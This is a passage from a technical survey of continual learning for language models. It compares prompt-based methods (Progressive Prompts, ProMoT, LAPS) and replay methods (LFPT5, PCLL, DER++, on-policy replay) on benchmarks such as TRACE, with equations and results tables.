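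$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p\big(y \mid [P_k, \dots, P_1, x]\big)$$

over the numbers in $P_k$ alone.

At test time, the system uses the task's name to determine how many prompts to use. A film review still gets $[P_1, x]$ after the system has learned fifteen tasks. Neither $P_1$ nor the backbone has changed since training on film reviews ended, so the model computes exactly what it computed then. In the score matrix, $R_{i,j}$ equals $R_{j,j}$ for every later stage $i$, so every term of backward transfer is zero. This also means that later learning can't improve performance on film reviews. The guarantee requires the correct task name, because with a wrong name the input gets the wrong set of prompts and the score can fall by any amount.

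Each task adds the same number of prompt rows to store, but the model has to read more rows for later tasks. In the longest T5 experiments, each prompt had 10 rows, so the fifteenth task had 150 rows in front of every input. To process one input from each of the fifteen tasks, the model reads 10 + 20 + … + 150 = 1,200 prompt rows, compared with 150 if each task used only its own prompt. At this prompt length, a hundredth task would need 1,000 rows.

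Razdaibiedina and colleagues also changed how they train the prompts. During training, each prompt passes through a small two-layer network, and the system adds the output to the original prompt. Afterwards it stores the sum and discards the network. With a five-row prompt on film reviews, this raised the accuracy of BERT-base, a small text-classifying model, from 85.8% to 91.4%, while full fine-tuning reached 92.9%. When the system did not add the original prompt back, the network lowered accuracy to 83.4%.

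### How much the earlier prompts help

Razdaibiedina and colleagues built a sequence of fifteen text classification tasks and ran it in three orders with T5-large. These are the average performances for three amounts of training data:

| Method | 20 examples per class | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 9.7 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| One shared prompt, trained on each task in turn | 17.4 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
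| LFPT5, which replays examples the model writes itself | 54.3 | 58.2 | 69.2 |
| A separate prompt per task | 69.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Progressive Prompts | 76.2 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Joint training | 70.7 | 72.5 | 76.3 |

Most of the gain comes from giving each task its own prompt. With 20 examples per class, separate prompts scored 52 points more than one shared prompt, and they also have zero forgetting. Giving the model the earlier prompts as well added 6.4 points. With 1,000 examples per class it added 2.5 points, because learning from other tasks helps less when a task has plenty of data.

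To isolate how much one task helps the next, Razdaibiedina and colleagues compared one prompt of 100 rows with two prompts of 50 rows, the first trained on a related task and then frozen. Averaged over six pairs of similar tasks, the two prompts scored 81.2 and the single prompt 80.3 with all the training data. With five examples per class, the scores were 68.2 and 57.5. The largest gain came from learning short film-review snippets (SST2) before longer film reviews (IMDb), which raised the five-example score from 61.1 to 91.2. Learning to detect duplicate questions first, however, lowered the five-example score on a paraphrase task from 86.9 to 84.3.

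The attention weights in T5's last encoder layer fit this pattern. The prompt for Amazon reviews attended most to the prompt for Yelp reviews, and the prompt for SST2 attended to the one for IMDb. A later prompt can give little attention to the prompts of unrelated tasks, but the model still has to process them.

On the standard benchmarks of 2023, Progressive Prompts led other methods by a wide margin when training data was scarce and by a small margin when it was plentiful. With T5-large, four tasks and 16 training examples per task, it averaged 75.1, and LFPT5 averaged 52.7. With BERT-base, five tasks and 115,000 examples per task, it averaged 77.9, against 76.3 for IDBR, a replay method built for BERT. Some of these comparisons give Progressive Prompts an advantage. In the BERT results, for example, it received dataset names, but the classifier in the method by de Masson d'Autume and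 colleagues, which averaged 70.6, did not.

### ProMoT: the prompt first, then the weights

A frozen backbone limits what a system can learn. On SuperGLUE, Progressive Prompts scored 77.2 after learning six other tasks, compared with 74.5 for ordinary prompt tuning and 81.3 for full fine-tuning. But training the weights also has drawbacks, even on a single task.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter multilingual T5 model on RTE, a task of answering "True" or "False" to whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False". They call this format specialization, meaning that the model learns the form of the answers and then uses it on other tasks too.

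They also found that the model learns the format first. Randomly shuffling RTE's labels keeps the answer format but removes the relationship between inputs and answers. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients on the shuffled and real data had a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps it was about 0.2, so by then the model was learning something beyond the format from the real data.

Their method, ProMoT, therefore trains in two stages. It first trains a soft prompt with the weights frozen, so that the prompt learns the format. It then freezes the prompt and trains the weights with the prompt still in place. For an input in another format, the user removes the prompt. ProMoT reached 92.78% on RTE, slightly above standard fine-tuning at 92.06%. Its trivia accuracy with one worked example was 17.64%, almost the same as before training (17.58%), while standard fine-tuning reduced it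 to 0.15%. Training the prompt and the weights at the same time gave only 0.75%, so the order of the two stages matters.

Wang and colleagues designed ProMoT for fine-tuning on one task or a mixture of tasks. Training on tasks in sequence creates a new problem, because the prompt for task 1 stays frozen while training on tasks 2, 3 and 4 changes the weights it was made for.

### Prompts that go stale, and how LAPS repairs them

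A toy model shows what happens to an old prompt when the model's weights change. Its output is $w(x + p)$, where $w$ is the only weight and $p$ is the prompt. After training on task A, $w = 2$ and $p = 2$, so the inputs 1 and 2 give 6 and 8. Training on task B then raises $w$ to 3, and the same prompt now gives 9 and 12. Changing $p$ from 2 to 5/6 brings the outputs to 5.5 and 8.5, close to the original values, while $w$ stays at 3. No single $p$ restores both outputs exactly, because input 1 needs $p = 1$ and input 2 needs $p = 2/3$. A real soft prompt has thousands of numbers to adjust, but it has to compensate for changes in billions of weights, and for every input of its task.

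LAPS makes this kind of repair after each task. Ye, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, combine it with ProMoT's two stages. For each new task, LAPS

1. trains a new prompt of 32 rows with the weights frozen,
2. freezes that prompt and trains all the weights on the new task,
3. adjusts every older prompt to the new weights, which stay frozen during this step,
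4. trains extra "control prompts" that lie between the task prompts.

After the last task, LAPS searches for the best mixture of prompts for each task.

The repair in step 3 is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. The teacher is the model as it was before step 2, together with the old prompt. The student is the new model with the prompt under repair. The student writes an answer token by token, and at each position LAPS compares the two models' probabilities for the next token $v$:

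$$\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the teacher and student give the same probabilities. If the teacher gives "True" a probability of 0.9 and "False" 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.23. Training changes the old prompt to reduce this sum.

Ye and colleagues prefer the teacher's probabilities to the correct answers because the memory buffer is small, with a replay ratio of 1%, and a correct answer gives much less information about the old behaviour than the full set of probabilities does. They mix the stored inputs with an equal number from the current task, citing earlier work that found divergence on current data predicts forgetting.

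The method leaves training on the new task unconstrained, whereas elastic weight consolidation limits changes to the weights. But each repair uses the result of the previous one as its teacher, so errors can build up. In a sequence of eight tasks, the first task's prompt is repaired seven times. Ye and colleagues note that distillation can also preserve the old model's mistakes, and they leave open when a prompt can make up for changed weights.

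### Mixing prompts across tasks

The old prompts are now usable again, but each still reflects only its own task. LAPS lets a task use a mixture. With two tasks, a mixture has two shares, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which add up to 1. The simplest mixture is $\lambda_1 P_1 + \lambda_2 P_2$, a point on the straight line between the prompts. LAPS bends that line with control prompts. With one control prompt $C$ it would use

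$$Z = \lambda_1^2 P_1 + 2\lambda_1\lambda_2\, C + \lambda_2^2 P_2$$

With shares of 1 and 0, this gives exactly $P_1$. With equal shares it gives $0.25P_1 + 0.5C + 0.25P_2$, so half of the mixture comes from $C$, which LAPS can train freely. This is a Bézier curve, or a Bézier simplex with more tasks.

To train the control prompts, LAPS draws each task's share at random, builds the mixture and measures its loss on stored examples of every task. It multiplies each task's loss by that task's share and mainly reduces the largest result. A mixture that is 80% task 1 and 20% task 2 is therefore trained mainly to do well on task 1.

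LAPS uses a cubic version, which needs 112 control prompts for eight tasks. On the largest model, these prompts add about 15 million parameters, or 0.18% of the backbone. But their number grows roughly with the cube of the number of tasks, so by the same formula twenty tasks would need 1,520 prompts, or about 200 million parameters at that model's width.

The final search uses Bayesian optimization, treating each task's validation score as a black box. It starts with 16 mixtures, including every task's own prompt, then fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the mixtures that look most promising. Each task gets up to 100 trials on up to 500 validation examples, with three runs each. LAPS therefore needs labelled validation data from every earlier task at the end of the sequence, as well as its memory buffer.

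The search often ended close to where it began. On the smallest model, the mixture for summarising meetings was 99.7% that task's own prompt. The mixture for judging opinions in Chinese posts drew 33% from its own prompt, 30% from a task on central bank statements and 29% from an arithmetic task. The mixtures raised the average by 0.78, 0.48 and 2.70 points on the three model sizes, compared with using each task's own repaired prompt.

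### The TRACE benchmark

Ye and colleagues tested LAPS on TRACE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, a different group from the one behind L2P, built this benchmark because older sequences consisted of simple classification tasks that many language models had already seen in training. TRACE has eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each, in this order:

| Task | What the model has to do | Score |
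|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | Judge the stance of a Chinese social media post towards a given target | Accuracy |
| FOMC | Label a US central bank statement as dovish, hawkish or neutral | Accuracy |
| MeetingBank | Summarise a city council meeting | Overlap with a reference summary |
| Py150 | Write the next line of a Python program | Similarity to the real line |
| ScienceQA | Answer a school science question and explain the answer | Accuracy |
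| NumGLUE-cm | Solve an arithmetic problem that needs everyday knowledge | Accuracy |
| NumGLUE-ds | Solve an arithmetic problem that needs scientific knowledge | Accuracy |
| 20Minuten | Simplify a German news article | Quality of the edits (SARI) |

The average over these tasks mixes four kinds of score, so a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing for every task.

Wang and colleagues had already run Progressive Prompts on TRACE with an older model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. With 500 training examples per task, it averaged 46.2, compared with 23.0 for sequential fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples per task, sequential fine-tuning reached 48.7. As in the 2023 experiments, prompts had the largest advantage when data were scarce.

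### Results on Qwen3

Ye and colleagues used the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. They trained on 5,000 examples per task and averaged the scores over eight runs of the finished model. Each cell shows average performance, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.2 | 35.7 | 39.6 |
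| Sequential fine-tuning | 50.0 (−9.3) | 60.6 (−6.7) | 58.9 (−10.1) |
| Replay | 54.4 (−4.1) | 64.9 (−2.7) | 65.2 (−2.9) |
| Progressive Prompts | 52.1 (0.0) | 57.0 (0.0) | 58.4 (0.0) |
| ProMoT | 58.0 (−4.4) | 63.4 (−2.0) | 67.3 (−0.2) |
| LAPS | 60.5 (−1.2) | 66.2 (−0.3) | 67.5 (+1.2) |

Progressive Prompts forgot nothing but scored lower than sequential fine-tuning on the two larger models. Sequential fine-tuning learned so much more from each task that its gains outweighed the 7 to 10 points per task it lost to forgetting. Zero forgetting is therefore a weak reason to choose a method when training data are plentiful.

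LAPS had the highest average at every model size. It beat ProMoT by 2.5 points on the smallest model, 2.8 on the middle one and 0.2 on the largest. The 0.2-point lead is too small to matter, and LAPS had little forgetting to correct on the largest model, where ProMoT's backward transfer was only −0.2. Two tests aren't enough to show whether old prompts generally lose less effectiveness in larger models.

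In an ablation, Ye and colleagues removed parts of LAPS. Without the repair, the control prompts and the search, LAPS should be equivalent to ProMoT. This version scored 57.3 on the 1.7B model and 64.3 on the 4B model, while ProMoT scored 58.0 and 63.4. These gaps suggest how noisy the scores are, so a difference of less than a point is weak evidence that one version is better than another.

| Version of LAPS | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
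|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.5 (−1.2) | 66.2 (−0.3) |
| Without repairing old prompts | 58.8 (−4.0) | 65.6 (−0.4) |
| Repair only | 59.8 (−2.1) | 65.8 (−0.7) |
| None of the three parts | 57.3 (−5.8) | 64.3 (−1.9) |

Repair alone accounts for most of LAPS's gain on both the 1.7B and 4B models, and the control prompts and the search add less than a point. Removing the repair from the complete system lowered average performance by 1.7 points and backward transfer by 2.8 on the 1.7B model, but made almost no difference on the 4B model. The search can apparently make up for some of the loss, since it also picks prompts that suit the final weights.

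When the task order was reversed, LAPS still had the highest average, at 57.4 on the 1.7B model and 62.0 on the 4B model, but it forgot more, with backward transfer falling to −2.7 and −5.7. On the 4B model, its final ScienceQA score was 62.7, compared with 92.4 in the normal order. In the reversed order, ProMoT scored 40.7 and sequential fine-tuning 9.8, while Progressive Prompts, which never changes the model's weights, scored 81.6.

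### Replay without forgetting

Replay improved sequential fine-tuning by 4 to 6 points but made Progressive Prompts worse. Ye and colleagues tested it on a version that doesn't concatenate the prompts, so the model uses only the current task's prompt. Replay lowered the average from 52.3 to 50.8 on the 1.7B model and from 58.9 to 55.1 on the 4B model. Backward transfer was already zero without replay, so there was no lost performance to restore. Adding control prompts and the search instead of replay raised the averages to 53.2 and 60.5. For ProMoT, replay lowered the average from 58.0 to 54.2 on the 1.7B model and raised it from 63.4 to 63.9 on the 4B model.

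In the same experiment, the version without concatenation scored 52.3 and 58.9, while the original design scored 52.1 and 57.0. Concatenating the earlier prompts had added several points on the fifteen classification tasks of 2023, many of which resembled one another. On TRACE, a prompt for Python code may be little help with a German news article. Ye and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results don't justify prompts that grow longer with every task.

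### A loss that backward transfer misses

NumGLUE-cm is the arithmetic task that needs everyday knowledge. In an example from *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a car park contains 48 car wheels, and the model has to work out the number of cars. The answer in the data is just "12". Qwen3 was already good at this task before any training on TRACE.

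| NumGLUE-cm accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.2 | 76.4 | 77.8 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 46.3 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| Progressive Prompts | 45.4 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| ProMoT | 47.7 | 63.1 | 69.3 |
| LAPS | 56.0 | 66.4 | 66.2 |

On NumGLUE-cm, every method that Ye and colleagues trained ended below the untrained model at all three model sizes, including the replay and distillation methods not shown here, the best of which reached 69.8 on the 8B model. Progressive Prompts lost 30 points on that model, yet its backward transfer was exactly zero. Its score was already 47.5 right after training on NumGLUE-cm, so the loss happened during that training or before it. The loss doesn't show in the averages either, because the gains on other tasks are larger. Adding a row for the untrained model at the top of the score matrix would make such losses visible.

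Ye and colleagues don't test what causes the loss. The nearest test comes from the TRACE experiments on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Wang and colleagues noticed that the NumGLUE answers are bare numbers and had GPT-4 write out the reasoning steps for the training data. In joint training on all eight tasks, this raised NumGLUE-cm accuracy from 33% to 69%, so training on bare numbers did hold back arithmetic in that model. But the model scored only 28% before training, even with six worked examples in its input, so it had little arithmetic ability to lose.

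On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues tested a self-distillation method that keeps the model close to its own earlier outputs while it learns. It scored 76.8 on NumGLUE-cm, compared with 62.0 for sequential fine-tuning, and came within about a point of the untrained score that Ye and colleagues measured. On MeetingBank, however, it scored 37.2, compared with 59.6 for sequential fine-tuning. Arithmetic ability can therefore survive training on TRACE, but the experiment changed the training method and kept the bare-number answers, so it doesn't show that those answers caused the loss.

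### When an input has no task name

Both systems need the task's name at test time. Progressive Prompts uses it to decide how many prompts to put before the input, and LAPS uses it to look up a mixture. Neither has a rule for inputs from an unseen task. LAPS can't search for a new mixture because its search needs labelled validation examples, and an unseen task has none. Neither paper reports an unseen-task score.

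Progressive Prompts can use no prompt on an unseen task. Its backbone never changes, so without prompts it is exactly the original model. Doing this on NumGLUE-cm would have gained 30 points with Qwen3-8B, even though that task was a seen one. However, something still has to recognise that the input is unfamiliar. ProMoT's rule is to remove the prompt for other formats, which leaves the user to decide when an input calls for that.

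LAPS can't return to the original model unless it keeps a copy, and sequential fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities. In the TRACE experiments, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat solved 26.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, a test outside the sequence, before fine-tuning on the eight tasks and 3.5% afterwards. With replay of old examples, it solved 3.0%. ProMoT's first stage should reduce such damage, as it did for a single task, but Ye and colleagues didn't measure general abilities after the full sequence.

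They leave to future work a router that would choose prompts from the input without a task label. Two earlier systems already infer the task from the input, EPI by choosing a single learned module and SAPT by mixing them all. A router that only chose among the stored prompts would still rely on the closed-world assumption, so it would help only with the eight seen tasks.

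## LFPT5 and PCLL: replaying examples that the model writes itself

Progressive Prompts and LAPS protect old tasks with a separate prompt for each. With replay, old tasks still contribute to the gradient while the model trains shared parameters on a new task. LFPT5 and PCLL use replay without storing real examples.

### Replaying stored examples

Plain experience replay adds a few real examples from the memory buffer $\mathcal{M}$ to every training step on a new task. The loss becomes

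$$\text{loss on the new task} \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of the model's prediction $f(x)$ against the correct answer $y$. Alternating between tasks A and B in the two-weight model was experience replay with a buffer of one example.

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, also stored the model's raw scores for each class, called logits, at the moment an example entered the buffer. Their method, DER++, adds a term that keeps the current scores $h(x)$ close to the stored ones $z$:

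$$\text{loss on the new task} \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in\mathcal{M}}\big[\lVert z - h(x)\rVert^2\big] \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

The label of a handwritten 2 gives only the right class, while the scores also show that this 2 looks rather like a 3. DER++ also keeps the labels because scores stored just after a sudden change of task may still be badly wrong. The version without labels is called DER.

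On CIFAR-10, split into five class-incremental tasks of two classes each, sequential fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 19.62 and joint training 92.20. The replay methods came in between:

| Images in the buffer | Experience replay | DER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.79 | 61.93 | 64.88 |
| 500 | 57.74 | 70.51 | 72.70 |
| 5,120 | 82.47 | 83.81 | 85.24 |

The stored scores added 20 points with 200 images in the buffer and less than 3 with 5,120, so they help most when the buffer is small. Ten scores per image take little space, but a language model scores its whole vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one 50-token answer would require storing 1.6 million scores. LFPT5, PCLL and LAPS avoid storing them by recomputing the old probabilities with the previous version of the model or prompt.

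Keeping real examples can also put private data at risk. A bank's dialogue system, for example, would have to store its customers' messages. Liu, Chang and Huang (2022), in *Incremental Prompting*, trained a soft prompt for each type of event that a text can mention and kept 20 real examples per type. Performance fell when they kept 10 and dropped sharply when they kept none. They concluded that their method relied heavily on stored data, and warned that storing it could lead to leaks. A buffer of real examples must also either grow with each task or keep fewer examples of each.

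### LFPT5: one prompt that solves tasks and generates examples

LAMOL (2019) trained one language model both to answer questions and to generate whole training examples from a special start token. In *LFPT5*, Qin and Joty (2021) trained a soft prompt of 300 rows to do both and kept T5-Large frozen. They designed the system for tasks with very little data, such as 16 labelled examples per class.

To solve a task, the model reads the prompt and a text, such as a news story, and outputs the label in words. To generate an example, it reads the prompt and a token that stands for a dataset, and outputs a text, a separator and a label. Training on a new dataset minimises

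$$\text{loss on the answers} + \lambda_{lm}\,(\text{loss on generating whole examples}) + \lambda_{kl}\,(\text{consistency loss})$$

The consistency loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old prompt's answer probabilities and the current prompt's, measured on the generated examples.

Suppose LFPT5 has learned to classify encyclopedia articles (DBPedia, 14 classes), product reviews (Amazon, 5) and questions (Yahoo, 10), and the next dataset is news stories (AGNews, 4). Before training on AGNews, it generates two examples for each of the 29 old classes. It discards any without a separator and mixes the rest, at most 58, with the 64 real news stories. For a new type of task, such as summarisation after classification, LFPT5 freezes the old prompt and adds a new one. Replay therefore works only among datasets of the same type, and LFPT5 needs the task type of each input.

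Qin and Joty ran three orders or samples of each sequence. The table has final scores over all the datasets of each type. "Named entities" means finding and labelling names of people, places and so on.

| Method | Classification (accuracy) | Named entities (F1) | Summarisation (average ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning in sequence | 28.47 | 44.34 | 15.67 |
| Elastic weight consolidation on the prompt | 29.09 | 44.68 | 15.85 |
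| Full fine-tuning in sequence | 40.11 | 43.07 | 15.71 |
| LFPT5 | 52.71 | 47.59 | 17.05 |
| Prompt tuning with real examples replayed | 67.23 | 48.72 | 17.48 |
| Joint prompt tuning | 76.08 | 54.32 | 19.78 |

The number of real examples matched the number LFPT5 generated, so the two rows compare the quality of the examples. Generated examples produced 63% of the gain from real ones on classification and about 75% on the other two task types, where the gains were small.

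The gap was widest for the oldest datasets. When DBPedia was the first of four datasets, final accuracy on it was 0 for plain prompt tuning, 48.57 for LFPT5 and 85.79 with real examples. Qin and Joty attribute the gap to wrong labels on some generated examples.

### PCLL: generating a varied set of utterances

In *Prompt Conditioned VAE*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) applied generative replay to two dialogue-system tasks, intent detection (deciding what a user wants) and slot filling (extracting details such as a restaurant's name). They argued that LAMOL's single start token controlled the generator too weakly. When they used LAMOL to generate examples for a banking dataset, it produced a request for the weather forecast and paired "I bought a used car" with the label "card linking".

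Their system, PCLL, replaces the token with a sentence that names the dataset, such as "For an utterance from the BANKING task". It also adds a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator that learns how a task's utterances vary. During training, it works in three steps:

1. A recognition network reads the sentence and a real utterance $x$, and outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$ of 128 numbers.
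2. A prior network outputs another distribution over $z$ from the sentence alone.
3. The language model, a 12-layer GPT-2, tries to reconstruct $x$ from the sentence and a sampled $z$.

For task $t$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,t)}\big[\log p(x\mid z,t)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,t)\,\Vert\, p(z\mid t)\big)$$

where $q$ is the recognition network's distribution and $p(z \mid t)$ the prior network's. The reconstruction term makes $z$ carry information about the utterance. The other term pulls the two distributions together, so that a $z$ drawn without any real utterance still decodes into a plausible one.

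To replay an old task, PCLL draws a new $z$ from the prior network and decodes it into an utterance. The same GPT-2 then labels the utterance. PCLL combines ordinary training on the generated examples with distillation from the previous model. Unlike LFPT5, it trains the backbone's weights.

Zhao and colleagues trained PCLL on a set of eight intent-detection tasks and a set of five slot-filling tasks, using six random orders for each set. For every new task, PCLL generated examples of earlier tasks, equal in number to 20% of the new task's examples.

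| Method | Intent detection (accuracy) | Slot filling (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 14.09 | 15.38 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 14.16 | 15.67 |
| LAMOL, one start token per task | 51.81 | 44.83 |
| Experience replay, 1% of real examples stored | 78.19 | 44.95 |
| A separate small module (adapter) per task | 81.15 | 58.21 |
| PCLL | 90.25 | 74.48 |
| PCLL without the autoencoder | 86.09 | 74.11 |
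| PCLL without the task's name | 72.37 | 66.40 |
| PCLL without distillation | 81.63 | 32.90 |
| Joint training | 96.25 | 80.80 |

PCLL beat the experience-replay baseline, which replays real examples, but the comparison is uneven because PCLL replayed more examples and used distillation, while the baseline used none. When PCLL generated only 1% as many examples as the new task contained, its intent-detection score fell to 73.61.

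The autoencoder added 4 points on intent detection and almost nothing on slot filling, where distillation added over 40. Naming the task added 18 points on intent detection and 8 on slot filling. However, PCLL also puts the sentence with the task's name before the utterance when it solves a task, so it needs the name at test time. Part of the gain may come because the name makes the task easier to solve, not because it improves replay.

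### Bad examples, wrong labels and repeated errors

A generator that has started to forget a task may produce examples of the wrong one. In *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) counted such errors by a LAMOL model that had learned to judge film reviews and then to track the state of a dialogue. Of the 641 examples it generated to replay the review task, 163 were dialogue examples. They describe a vicious circle in which forgetting produces more examples of the wrong task, and training on these causes more forgetting.

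To fix this, they put the question before the text in every example. The film-review task always asks the same question, but its texts can begin in many different ways, so starting with the question makes the generator less likely to drift into another task. Together with extra training on old questions, this eliminated all 163 errors.

Over three tasks in six orders, the new format alone raised LAMOL's average score from 79.5 to 81.5. It also raised the average with real examples from 81.0 to 82.4, so most of the gain came from the format being easier to learn rather than from better replay data. In the original format, the gap between real and generated examples was only 1.5 points, compared with 14.5 for LFPT5 on classification. Much of this difference is probably because LAMOL's generator had learned from thousands of examples per task and LFPT5's from 16 per class.

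Generating more examples helps up to a point. PCLL scored 84.09 on intent detection when it generated 5% as many examples as the new task had, 90.25 with 20% and 91.31 with 100%. LFPT5's summarisation score was highest with four generated examples per dataset, and 32 did no better, although the differences were within the variation between runs.

Repeated replay is riskier, because the model that labels the examples for one round learned from the labels of the previous round. Suppose a model labels every input from its first task correctly, and each new version agrees with the one before it on 95% of those inputs. If every disagreement is a new error, only 65% of the labels are right after seven more tasks, whereas stored real labels would all still be right.

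Zhao and colleagues found signs of this decay in PCLL. In the examples it generated for its first task, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.80 after one task to 0.73 after four and 0.69 after eight. PCLL can also lose rare classes. It hardly ever generated examples of the intent "meal", which makes up 0.13% of the training examples in a flight-booking dataset. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) attributes such decay to replacing real data with synthetic samples, which undermines the statistical assumptions of maximum-likelihood training whichever generative model supplies the samples.

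Some systems filter the examples before replaying them. *Dual-LoRA and Quality-Enhanced Pseudo Replay for Multimodal Continual Food Learning* (2025) describes a model that lists the ingredients in a photograph several times and selects what to replay by majority vote. According to the survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025), SSR has the latest model refine the generated examples and then selects good ones by clustering.

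One can also store the real inputs and regenerate only the answers. This prevents drift in the inputs but is less private. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stabilizing Language Models under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, storing 64 prompts per old task. Before each new task, the previous model answers the stored prompts, and the new model learns to match its probabilities. They tested the method on a 219-million-parameter model that learned small sets of facts.

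They also isolated the effect of those probabilities by replaying the same generated answers in two ways. After two tasks, the average loss was 0.291 when the model trained on the answers as plain text and 0.237 when it matched the probabilities. But the method can't restore anything the previous model has already lost. On a test of school maths problems, Qwen3 models kept the required answer format, but the share of correct answers they retained varied between runs at 0.6 billion parameters and got worse at 1.7 billion.

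### On-policy replay

The on-policy replay of Chen and colleagues is a current form of the idea for full fine-tuning of large language models. It also stores old prompts and lets the latest model answer them, but it keeps only the best answers. After each task, it

1. generates one answer to each stored prompt from earlier tasks,
2. scores every answer,
3. keeps the highest-scoring answers, in equal numbers for each old task,
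4. mixes them into the next task's data and trains as usual, without a teacher model or an extra loss.

The default version scores answers with each task's own metric, so it also needs the correct answers. A label-free version uses the model's average log-probability per token, a measure of its confidence.

Replaying an answer that the model wrote itself changes the model less than replaying a reference answer. If the model gives each token of its own answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 per token. If it gives each token of a reference answer a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20 per token, so replaying that answer moves the weights further.

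The table below gives average performance on the eight TRACE tasks with a buffer of 1% of the training data. Backward transfer is in brackets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 55.0 (−13.9) | 58.3 (−10.9) | 50.8 (−17.1) |
| Replay of real examples | 62.6 (−4.3) | 65.9 (−3.4) | 58.3 (−5.4) |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 (−1.0) | 64.6 (−1.2) | 57.0 (−1.3) |
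| On-policy replay, scored by task metric | 65.5 (−2.3) | 68.1 (−2.0) | 61.9 (−2.9) |
| On-policy replay, scored by confidence | 65.1 (−2.1) | 67.8 (−1.8) | 61.5 (−2.7) |

LAPS reached 67.5 on Qwen3-8B, in experiments where sequential fine-tuning and replay scored within a point of the figures here. So on-policy replay did about as well without prompts or task names at test time, although it forgot slightly more.

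On-policy replay scores higher on average than replaying real examples only when the buffer is small. With a buffer of 10% of the data, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.92 with on-policy replay and 66.08 with real examples, although it still forgot less with on-policy replay (−0.65 against −1.37).

Chen and colleagues also replayed the worst-scoring answers instead of the best, and backward transfer fell to −3.47, compared with −1.37 for real examples. In their abstract, they credit the gains to the answers coming from the model itself, but the bad answers came from the same model and prompts. The experiment therefore supports their later statement that the filter is decisive.

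The confidence filter fails when the model is confidently wrong. On the arithmetic task NumGLUE-cm, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.57 with that filter, 61.64 with no replay and 67.67 with the task-metric filter.

### What replay does for a task it never replays

The replay loss is an average over examples of seen tasks, with no term for unseen tasks, and minimizing it can make the model worse at an unseen task. In the two-weight model, take an unseen task C with input (0, 1) and target 1. After training on A, both weights are 1, so the model happens to solve C. Training on B without replay leaves $w_2$ at 1, so the model still solves C. With replay of A, the weights move to (−1, 3), which solves A and B but raises the loss on C from 0 to 4.

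Neither LFPT5 nor PCLL reports a score on unseen tasks. LFPT5 would use the same prompt for an unseen classification dataset as for the old ones, and that prompt was trained only on the old datasets' labels. For an unseen task, PCLL would need a sentence containing a task name it had never been trained on.

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, measured the effect of replay on unseen tasks. They started from T0, a version of T5 that had learned to follow instructions on 50 datasets and could also handle 12 others it had never trained on. They then taught the 3-billion-parameter version one new task, such as writing haiku, while replaying 0%, 0.25% or 1% of the data from the 50 datasets and none from the other 12.

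Without replay, the model catastrophically forgot how to do the 12 unseen datasets. With 0.25% replay, its performance on them was almost stable, and with 1% it did not change. The amount of replay made no difference to how well the model learned the new task. With 1% replay, its performance on the 12 datasets also held up as it learned eight new tasks in sequence.

Replay can therefore protect a model's performance on datasets that aren't in the buffer, probably because the 50 replayed datasets and the 12 unseen ones rely on the same skill of following instructions. It preserved what T0 could already do on the unseen datasets but did not teach it anything new about them.

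A narrower buffer did not give this protection on TRACE. Even with replay of the eight tasks, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lost most of its ability to solve GSM8K maths problems. The breadth of the buffer is the obvious candidate for the cause, but the two experiments also used different models and data, so they don't isolate its effect. Some methods already replay broader data. GeRe, which Chen and colleagues cite, replays general text samples to preserve the abilities a model gained in pretraining.

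## Diana: four kinds of prompt, chosen by format and by key

Diana looks up prompts by key, as L2P does, gives each task its own prompt, as Progressive Prompts does, and replays real examples from a memory buffer. It also trains its backbone, so giving an old task its own prompt cannot fully protect it from forgetting. Dai and colleagues designed Diana for inputs that arrive without a task name, including some from unseen tasks.

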